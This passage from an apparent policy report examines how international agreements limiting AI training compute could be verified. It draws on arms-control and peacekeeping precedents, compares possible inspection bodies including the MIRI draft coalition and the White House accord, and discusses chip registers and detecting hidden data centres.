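The two sets of findings can be reconciled because Fortna's observers usually watched over a ceasefire that the parties had accepted, whereas the Hultman studies of violence cover wars still in progress. An observer's reports help parties that want to stop fighting, but not those that expect to gain by continuing. However, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) found that larger numbers of troops also made a difference to how long peace lasted after civil wars, so observers may not always be enough even after a ceasefire.

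Later work broadly supports peacekeeping, though it provides less evidence about observers. To reduce selection bias, Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) matched conflicts that received a UN mission with similar ones that did not. They found that missions made peace last longer after a war, but found no clear effect on how soon a war in progress ended. Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna reviewed the literature in 2021 and found a strong and consistent link between peacekeeping and less violence. Two of the three had helped to create the field, but most of the studies they reviewed were by other people.

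### Sinai, eastern Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Statistics on peacekeeping combine missions with very different sponsors. Egypt and Israel tried several successive arrangements in the Sinai desert, and their experience shows how much the sponsor can matter. A UN force was stationed on the Egyptian side of the border for a decade, until President Nasser told it to leave in May 1967. It left, and war broke out within three weeks.

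After the 1973 war, Israel agreed with Egypt to withdraw from two strategic mountain passes, and both governments accepted an American early-warning mission there. From 1976, up to 200 American civilians ran watch stations and fields of ground sensors to detect approaching vehicles and people. They also checked the surveillance stations that Egypt and Israel each kept near the passes. They reported to both governments and the UN, but could not have stopped an attack. UN troops patrolled the surrounding buffer zone, and American aircraft photographed the area. The mission recorded mostly minor violations before it closed in 1982.

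Its successor, the Multinational Force and Observers, verifies the limits on troops and weapons in the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. The Soviet Union opposed a UN force, so Egypt, Israel and the United States set one up outside the UN. Its civilian observers check the limits at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either side asks. The force also includes infantry, some of them American, but has no duty to fight to enforce the treaty. It reports violations, which the parties are supposed to correct. Egypt and Israel have not gone to war since they signed the treaty.

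American sponsorship probably did more for this peace than the sensors did. The United States gave Egypt and Israel large amounts of aid, which either could expect to lose by attacking, and an invader would have had to pass American soldiers. The US government also told Israel in writing that it would consider measures such as emergency supplies if Egypt broke the treaty. But the peace might have survived without any of this, because Egypt had got the whole Sinai peninsula back, Israel no longer faced its strongest neighbour as an enemy, and a wide strip of desert made a surprise attack difficult.

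In eastern Ukraine, a large monitoring mission worked without such a sponsor. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and Ukraine, sent unarmed civilians in March 2014, and they later monitored the Minsk ceasefires between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists. By the end, the mission had hundreds of monitors, drones and cameras. Separatist forces often blocked its patrols, its drones were regularly jammed, and it saw little of the border with Russia. The monitors published daily reports and arranged local truces so that engineers could repair water pipes and power lines. They could not punish anyone and generally did not assign blame.

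In some years the OSCE's monitors in Ukraine recorded several hundred thousand ceasefire violations. Deaths fell steeply after 2015. The mission may have contributed to this, but so may the stable front line and the trenches along it. After Russia launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, the OSCE evacuated its monitors. Russia then blocked an extension of their mandate, which expired on 31 March.

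Better monitoring would hardly have prevented the invasion. The United States had been warning of it for months, and anyone could buy satellite photographs of the Russian build-up. Russia expected to gain from war even if everyone saw it coming. The mission was also weak because it depended on the consent of a state whose conduct was in question, and more drones would not have changed that.

Ukraine had earlier relied on promises without a monitor. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. In return, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and gave up roughly 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads. Under the memorandum's "assurances", the signatories must consult if questions arise and seek action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faces aggression involving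 nuclear weapons, but they are not obliged to defend Ukraine.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Ukraine requested the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia refused to attend. The United States and Britain responded to the annexation with sanctions and aid that the memorandum had not required. A monitor could have contradicted Moscow's early denials that its soldiers were in Crimea, but few governments believed those denials anyway.

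Walter's conditions for a credible guarantee help to explain the failure. A guarantor needs its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish a violator and a way of showing, at real expense or risk to itself, that it will act, such as stationing troops in advance. The United States had the force, but it had put no troops in Ukraine and had deliberately avoided a promise that would commit it to fight. Russia was both a signatory and the most likely violator. The memorandum was only partly to blame, because Ukraine had limited control over the warheads, would have faced severe consequences for keeping them and may not have been able to get a firmer promise.

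### When rivals do the checking

The United States and the Soviet Union had no outsider to inspect their nuclear weapons, and in the early 1960s they could not agree on how far to inspect each other. They disagreed over whether a complete test ban needed three or seven on-site inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground explosions. Each visit would have provided assurance but also an opportunity for espionage, according to War on the Rocks. The two sides also had not settled how the inspections would work.

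A simple calculation shows what the four extra visits were worth. Suppose seismographs pick up 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them secret tests. Inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. The chance of catching at least one is then

1 − (65/70 × 64/69 × 63/68) ≈ 0.20

with three inspections, and about 0.42 with seven. Four more visits double the detection probability, but even seven would miss the cheating more often than not. Other intelligence would have improved the odds by pointing inspectors to the right places. So the number did matter, but no number on the table offered certainty.

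The real obstacle may have been opposition on both sides rather than the numbers. Many Soviet officials regarded any inspection as spying, and many in the American military and the Senate opposed a complete ban. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

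By 1987 the Soviet Union had become willing to accept inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and allowed each to inspect the other. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could demand up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first. Each side also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles without an outside verifier or guarantor.

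Several things made the INF treaty easier than a limit on compute would be. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and tension with the West. Missiles are large and have few civilian uses. Each side also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that when states comply well with a treaty, it is often because the treaty required little that they were unwilling to do. The INF treaty required a good deal, but it left both sides able to deter an attack.

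Rivals could also punish each other without a guarantor. In 1983 American satellites detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk whose location breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States refused to complete a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. This worked because Moscow wanted the new treaty, but it took six years.

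Inspections under the INF treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and no neutral inspector could examine the missile and publish a finding. America's allies eventually accepted the accusation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. An outside verifier might have settled the facts sooner, but it could not have made Russia give up a weapon it wanted.

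### A capable verifier in Iran

Unlike the INF treaty, the 2015 agreement with Iran had an outside verifier. Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, and the IAEA checked that it kept to the limits. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily, and instruments measured enrichment continuously. The agency also tracked uranium from the mine onwards and centrifuges from the production of their parts. If Iran refused inspectors entry to an undeclared site, the agreement allowed up to 24 days to resolve the dispute and let them in. The IAEA could report a breach but had no power to punish it.

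The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, apart from small excesses in its stock of heavy water. The United States still withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019, started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021 (the deal allowed 3.67%), and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022.

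Donald Trump had objected that important limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Inspectors could not have answered those objections in any report. Days before the withdrawal, Israel published documents about Iran's past weapons work, which gave the critics another argument but did not show that Iran was exceeding the agreed limits.

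The consequences of a breach were also unequal. If Iran broke the agreement, any of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the move. Nothing comparable deterred the United States from leaving, and European governments could not persuade many firms to risk American penalties by trading with Iran. The case gives little reason to doubt the quality of the inspections. For about two years they supplied the confidence the agreement was supposed to depend on, but one party no longer wanted the agreement.

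### How far the record applies to AI

Most of these arrangements could tolerate delays in inspection. American officials estimated that, under the 2015 limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, so a 24-day dispute over access was tolerable. Uranium also leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards. A developer with enough chips could exceed a FLOP limit within days, as in the earlier example, so an inspector who waited 24 days could arrive to find the chips idle and the finished model already copied elsewhere. The permanent inspection teams at Votkinsk and Magna are therefore a better precedent for compute than a yearly quota of visits.

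Violations may also be harder to detect. The War on the Rocks article cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, immobile and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, for political as well as technical reasons. A training cluster resembles both cases, because the building is easy to find but the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. The successes with missiles are therefore fairly encouraging for locating large data centres, but much less so for establishing what they compute.

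The largest difference between these cases and agreements on AI compute may be how much a cheater could gain. A few hidden missiles would not have let either superpower disarm the other, whereas a secret training run might produce a decisive lead. In most of the successful cases, the temptation to cheat was modest, so they are not evidence that an observer would be enough when the temptation is large.

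Walter's distinction between states and factions is useful for compute agreements. Governments that limit their compute keep their armies and nuclear weapons. As long as these forces still protect them, they resemble states after a war, which can survive being cheated and can make good use of a monitor. If a secretly trained model could defeat those defences, the governments would be closer to a faction that has given up its weapons, and they would need a guarantor that could itself withstand the model.

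Selection bias will also affect any future evidence from compute agreements, because the first governments to admit observers will probably be the ones that already want restraint. Several years without incident would therefore be weak evidence that observers could restrain a government that had changed its mind.

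## Choosing the outside party and its mandate

The INF treaty relied on American and Soviet inspectors, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on an international agency. A compute agreement could copy either arrangement or combine them. The choice affects how soon inspections could start and how much access each government would give the inspectors.

### Mutual inspection or a third party

Baker and colleagues set out the main trade-off. A state may trust a third party more readily than a rival, whose inspectors might steal information or tamper with equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it lacks a major power's intelligence services.

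Setting up a new agency could take years. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957. If training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 128-fold in that time. American and Soviet inspectors, by contrast, began work seven months after their leaders signed the INF treaty. An existing agency can also start much faster than a new one. The IAEA was ready to monitor the Iran deal six months after negotiators agreed on it, because it already had trained inspectors and laboratories, which nobody has yet built up for AI chips.

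An outside party's lack of intelligence would matter most in the search for hidden data centres. Even the IAEA has needed governments' help to detect undeclared nuclear activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that states supplied information about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence given to the agency led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could share intelligence with a third party in the same way. But a rival will pass on only what suits it, and the inspected state will suspect every tip. The outside party could limit these problems by accepting tips from both sides and treating them only as grounds for investigation, not as proof of a violation.

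Baker and colleagues also propose a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. For example, an American office might send Brazilians to interview engineers at a Chinese data centre. The office could start quickly and draw on American intelligence. But the gain in trust would be modest, because the interviewers would still work for the American government, and Chinese officials would have to believe that the interviewers' nationality mattered more than their employer.

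### Direct and indirect verification

An inspector can visit a data centre or check on the national regulator that is supposed to supervise it. Harack and colleagues call the first approach direct verification. In indirect verification, the inspector works through an intermediary, usually a domestic institution. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits whether governments have the laws and staff to supervise their airlines, but leaves that supervision to the governments. Under a similar compute agreement, an international body would check whether American and Chinese regulators kept accurate chip registers and followed up on suspicious purchases.

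Harack and colleagues expect the checking side to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information. The inspected side will probably prefer indirect verification, which lets it keep its most valued secrets from foreigners.

Indirect verification loses the most reliability when the government itself is cheating. A regulator has good reason to catch a company that hides a training run from the government, but it is unlikely to report a run that the government ordered. Suppose a regulator finds 80% of large violations by companies acting alone and covers up all those ordered by the government, and foreign reviewers who read its files notice 10% of the cover-ups. Indirect verification then catches 80% of the companies' violations but only 10% of the government's, and a rival government will worry mainly about the latter.

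States can also send experts to examine each other, which Harack and colleagues call peer certification. Their example is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious shortcomings, which banks respond to. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is listed.

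This is encouraging evidence for observers who guarantee nothing, because it suggests that a published finding can harm a country when private firms act on it. Chip suppliers might respond to a similar list. But most countries on the grey list need foreign banks more than the banks need them, and a chip supplier would find it much harder to stop selling to the United States or China.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether a compute agreement needs an international institution. They think one is particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together, which fits Dai's argument about the number of parties. They also point out that every such body faces the difficulty of showing its members enough of its work to earn their trust without leaking secrets.

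### The candidates

Proposals differ in who would control the outside body and what it would have to do.

| Candidate | Who controls it | Would it watch? | Would it judge? | Would it guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Its member states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint secretariat | The United States and China | Yes | In part | No |
| Coalition in the MIRI draft | A council of the United States and China | Yes | The two governments would, separately | Member states might; the technical body would not |
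| Middle power or neutral state | Its own government | Yes | If both rivals accept it | Possibly |
| Private verifier | Its owners, under national law | Yes | On narrow questions | No |

The IAEA is the most familiar model. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the largest AI projects would probably need a similar agency that could inspect systems and require audits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the idea that year. Most states could join such an agency. Its inspectors would report to a board of governments, which would decide whether a state had complied.

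But a compute agency would have to start with its strongest members, the United States and China, and the IAEA has never had to fully inspect either. The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China open only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

Its verdicts would also depend on votes. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia were among those against. A government that lost such a vote could dismiss the finding as political even if the inspectors' measurements were sound.

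Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it would find it much easier to let inspectors from an international agency into its chip factories than inspectors from the government of China, which claims Taiwan as its territory. The MIRI draft points out that Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests something similar for AI.

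Daley's technical secretariat would be run jointly by the United States and China, so they wouldn't need to find a neutral party. Brazil and Argentina have had a joint nuclear agency since 1991. It sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites, and the IAEA also checks both countries. The two governments had started to reconcile before they created the agency, so it is weak evidence that hostile rivals could do the same.

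A secretariat under two governments could also deadlock just when it found something serious. One way around this is the model of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which since 1981 has had nine judges, three chosen by each country and three from elsewhere. In 1984 two of the Iranian judges assaulted a Swedish colleague, yet the tribunal carried on and settled thousands of claims. Its task was easier than a compute secretariat's would be, because it dealt mostly with money and could pay American winners from a fund of Iranian assets. Still, giving third-country members the deciding votes could prevent either rival from blocking a joint secretariat alone.

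### The coalition in the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal is the MIRI draft of November 2025, which combines a joint body with separate national checks. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would receive chip registers and choose the methods for continuous on-site verification of declared data centres. If those methods could not give enough assurance about a site, its operator would have to switch off the chips. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

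The technical body would have less authority than this suggests, because either government could veto its decisions. Its Director-General could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, which would each run their own verification with help from their intelligence services. In practice, the two governments would judge each other, using the technical body as a monitor.

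The draft's rules for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, have a serious weakness. The Council would have to approve every visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any inspection of their own territory. If the Council did approve a visit, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision. A host could face up to 20 visits a year.

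The draft models these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its default. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. (No member has ever requested one.) If China blocked a visit, the United States would become more suspicious but would not know what was at the site. Adopting the convention's default would remove this problem, but it might lead a country to refuse to sign the agreement.

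Other countries might object to this arrangement. A French company planning a medium-sized run would need permission from American and Chinese officials, and would have to show the technical body its code and training data. Both rivals would receive what the technical body learned. The draft's argument for a small Council is that an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to agree. That is an advantage in a fast-moving field, but is unlikely to satisfy a government that has no vote.

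### Middle powers and private verifiers

A state outside the rivalry could analyse compliance instead, an option Harack and colleagues mention. They also favour putting a neutral data centre, where both rivals could have sensitive evidence tested, in a country not strongly aligned with either. They doubt that hosting it would give the country much power over the others, particularly if several countries had such centres.

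The 1953 Korean armistice is a discouraging precedent for letting each side choose its own neutral inspectors. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland for the supervisory commission, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each side picked countries it expected to be sympathetic, so the two pairs often disagreed, as the rivals did. Their inspectors were supposed to watch ports of entry for new troops and weapons, but the teams in the North saw little, and in 1956 the UN Command made the teams in the South leave.

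A single state acceptable to both the United States and China might do better, but states with influence over AI compute are rarely neutral. The Netherlands and Japan could act as guarantors by threatening to withhold their chipmaking machines, but both are American allies that already restrict sales of these machines to China. Switzerland would probably be more acceptable as a judge, but it has much less leverage.

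Private firms could take on part of the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board compares this to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking their customers' identities. Under the board's scheme, companies that rent out chips would check developers' notices. These companies could also serve only certified developers from participating countries. They could probably start quickly, since they already know who rents their chips.

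Cloud companies acting as verifiers would be checking the customers who pay them. Google and some other large developers own data centres, so they would be checking themselves. A Chinese cloud company also could not report a training run that Beijing wants to hide. Private verifiers of this kind suit an agreement aimed mainly at companies that evade their own governments.

A private body from outside the industry may have more freedom. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismographs near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists were taking readings there within months. They couldn't rule on compliance or punish anybody, but their presence showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments on its soil. This was useful evidence of Soviet intentions at a time when many in Washington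 doubted them, though the Soviet leadership could have cut it off at any moment by sending the scientists home.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies have recently promised to let outsiders examine their work. This arrangement is the nearest current example of observers who do not also act as guarantors, but it is voluntary and domestic. No rival government takes part, so these promises cannot show whether China would believe an observer in California, or whether the United States would believe one in China.

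In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

According to the MIRI draft, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. They work for an agency that can close the plant, whereas an evaluator invited by a company depends on that company's continued goodwill. The draft proposes embedding American and Chinese auditors in some high-risk organisations.

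Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company must monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text, under which the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore accurately report that weak controls were working as the company had designed them. The accord also sets no limit on compute for the auditor to check.

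The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It creates no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their auditors without waiting for the government to license anyone. It adds that because the companies' promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that broke them. That would put some force behind an auditor's findings, but the FTC would have to learn of them first, and none of the accord's four layers requires the auditor to publish anything.

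Letting companies choose their auditors could also lower standards. Without common rules, a company can hire the cheapest or least demanding firm. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim for their board committees to meet by then.

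For the technical controls themselves, the companies have to produce only "a roadmap and timeline" by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither news report names an auditor that any company had hired. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so the first ones may have to start work without an agreed benchmark.

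### The terms that decide independence

Good experimental evidence suggests that inspectors report less truthfully when the inspected party chooses and pays them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with a different system. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other experts repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

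The experiment changed several terms at once, so it does not show which one mattered most. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the state regulator could close them down. Truthful observers may have less effect without such a threat. But the result is still a reason for concern about the White House accord, which lets companies choose their own auditors, as the factories did before the experiment.

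A compute agreement's verifier could lose its independence as early as the appointment stage. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese Council would appoint the Director-General for four years, with a possible second term, and could recall them early. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither government could dismiss a Director-General alone. But either could presumably block a second term, so a Director-General who wanted one would have a reason to avoid offending either government. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

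Protection against early dismissal also matters. In 2002 the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to remove its head, José Bustani, partway through his second term. The US government accused him of mismanagement, while he attributed his removal to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, but only after a successor had taken over.

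Being paid by a government can also compromise inspectors, though less obviously. The UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which went on paying them. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The Security Council replaced the commission that December with one that employed its own staff. This is a strong argument against staffing a compute agreement with inspectors borrowed from the rivals' security services, however skilled they are technically.

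The inspected party can pay for an inspection without controlling the result. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei funded and staffed a centre in England that examined its products for security flaws. A British official chaired the board that oversaw the centre, and in 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering. It could publish that criticism because Huawei did not control the board. The MIRI draft would fund its coalition from contributions by the Council's members, initially just the United States and China. If both paid several years in advance, neither could easily cut off an inspector's funding over an unwelcome finding.

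A state may also protect itself by refusing particular inspectors. Some right of refusal is reasonable, since an inspector might be a spy. But in September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country, according to the agency. The MIRI draft would require both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors.

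To see the cost, suppose a pool contains ten inspectors. Three would find a well-hidden violation 90% of the time, and the other seven would find it 40% of the time. One inspector drawn at random has a chance of

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

If the inspected state can strike out the three best inspectors, the chance of detection falls to 0.40. If it can strike out only one, the chance is still about 0.51. A small quota of refusals would therefore protect the state from the inspector it distrusts most without reducing detection much.

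Whoever controls publication can suppress a finding. The MIRI draft protects the United States and China well on this point, because the technical body may not withhold information from either of them. Everyone else would depend on what those two governments chose to reveal. This matters if the agreement relies on allies, parliaments or chip suppliers to punish cheating.

Publishing everything would expose secrets, but an outside party could publish its conclusion and keep the evidence confidential. It could also have an unconditional right to announce that a state had refused it access, which would reveal almost nothing about the site. Similarly, American company law normally requires a listed company to disclose within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed.

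Even a body with good formal terms can gradually adopt the outlook of those it inspects, which is known as capture. Inspectors who work permanently at one site are especially exposed. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim investigated why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had missed warning signs before the financial crisis. One interviewee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." His report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and weakened their findings to reach agreement with colleagues. Rotating inspectors between sites would help, but some of their knowledge of each site would be lost.

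Some signs of capture are visible from outside. Findings may become milder between the first draft and the final report, or inspectors may leave for well-paid jobs at the companies they inspected. In a compute agreement, the equivalent of the Gujarat readings would be a cluster of training runs declared just below the limit, none of which anyone had examined closely. Honest developers might also stop just short of a limit, so the cluster would be a reason to look further rather than proof of capture.

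Repeat inspections give a more direct test. Suppose a second team revisits a random sample of sites and finds six violations that were already there at the first visit. The first team claims to catch 70% of violations, but it had reported only one of the six. If its claim were true and the six cases were independent, the chance of its reporting one or none would be

0.3⁶ + 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.01.

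A 1% chance is low enough to justify an investigation, although the first team might be badly trained rather than captured. The test works only if the second team is independent of the first, so the rivals would have good reason to keep some inspectors of their own even after appointing an outsider.

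## Counting chips and accounting for their use

A monitor checking a limit on training runs has to find out how many chips a state has, where they are and what they have been computing. Baker and colleagues split this work into four subgoals, one for each route to a violation described earlier: false declarations, forbidden work that is declared, extra work at known data centres, and hidden clusters. A cap on chip ownership would be much simpler to check. Once a state had declared its chips, the monitor would only have to look for undeclared ones, because what the chips computed would not matter.

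Yonadav Shavit set out much of the method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model during training for inspectors to check later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, reviewed ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres.

The limit determines how accurate the count has to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP. It would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. These limits are low even by the standards of mid-2025, when 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took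 about 4 × 10²⁴.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days if, as in the first worked example, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100) and runs at 40% utilisation (the share of that speed achieved in practice). The MIRI draft assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which would cut the time to about 12 days. In either case, the monitor must be able to notice that 1,000 chips are missing.

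### Building the register

Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state's register would list the type, number and location of the chips, the connections between them and, where possible, their serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

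The monitor can compare these declarations with sales records. The draft calls for collecting several years of these records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. An outsider working alone can make a rough estimate from company accounts and trade statistics, but it needs customer lists to trace individual chips. To get those lists, it needs help from the government with authority over the seller, which may not be the government of the inspected state.

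Company records would be a stronger check on some countries than on others. Nvidia's records could show what Chinese companies had bought legally, even if China refused to help. They would be a weaker check on the United States, because the US government has authority over Nvidia. TSMC's production records could partly make up for this weakness, since Taiwan could supply them without going through the US government. For chips that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made, the monitor would depend mostly on information from China or on foreign intelligence.

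New chips are easier to register than existing ones because inspectors can follow them from the factory to the data centre. The draft would halt production at any factory where inspectors could not do this. Existing chips are numerous and may have passed through several owners. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. A register that covered 99.9% of 2 million chips would still miss 2,000, enough for two hidden clusters that could each reach the limit within a month.

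### Inspecting declared sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way of locating chips that could start at once. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that could prove roughly where they are without a visit. A chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because the signal has to travel there and back and cannot exceed the speed of light. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could fake its location, and existing chips probably need better protection against this.

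Both methods need the inspected state's consent. In return, the state can limit what inspectors learn, because inspectors can count chips without seeing any code.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a state has 2 million chips on its register and has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 6,000 entries at random and go to look for those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

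1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

An international agency could easily carry out six thousand checks. If one chip were missing, the inspectors would have to follow it up, because it might only be a clerical error. The larger weakness is that sampling can expose false entries in the register but not chips that were never registered.

The building itself may also have hidden rooms. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a nuclear plant's design during construction. Inspectors would also need to look for power supplies that bypass the meters.

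### Looking for undeclared chips

An outsider can start searching for data centers alone, using commercial satellite images, news reports and social media posts about construction. A site's visibility depends largely on its power use. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling can roughly double that, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 needs about 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories use.

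According to the MIRI draft, data centres with more than 100,000 H100s would likely be hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find ones with about 10,000. The draft describes the prospects of finding ones with 1,000 as unclear, and the search as likely to become quite difficult below 100. This is a serious problem for the draft's limit, because a cluster that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month is in the range where detection is uncertain.

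Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because they think a careful state could evade them. They point out, however, that hiding a site usually adds cost and means more people know about it. Suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment may also have records of an unusual order. An outsider could ask for those records but would generally need a government's help to get them. To enter a suspicious building, it would need the inspected state's consent, given either at the time or in advance through inspection rights in the treaty.

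The monitor would depend on the major states' intelligence services to find well-hidden sites. The draft recommends that governments use these services to estimate each other's chip holdings before the agreement takes effect. This seems sensible, because states will have more reason to hide chips once they expect a limit.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so a monitor has fewer places to watch. Tracking still works when a developer uses several data centres as one.

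### What employees could reveal

Baker and colleagues list six "layers" of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle cover all four subgoals on its own. Three layers depend on hardware in or around the chips, much of which nobody has built or properly tested. The other three (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) depend mainly on people and could start sooner.

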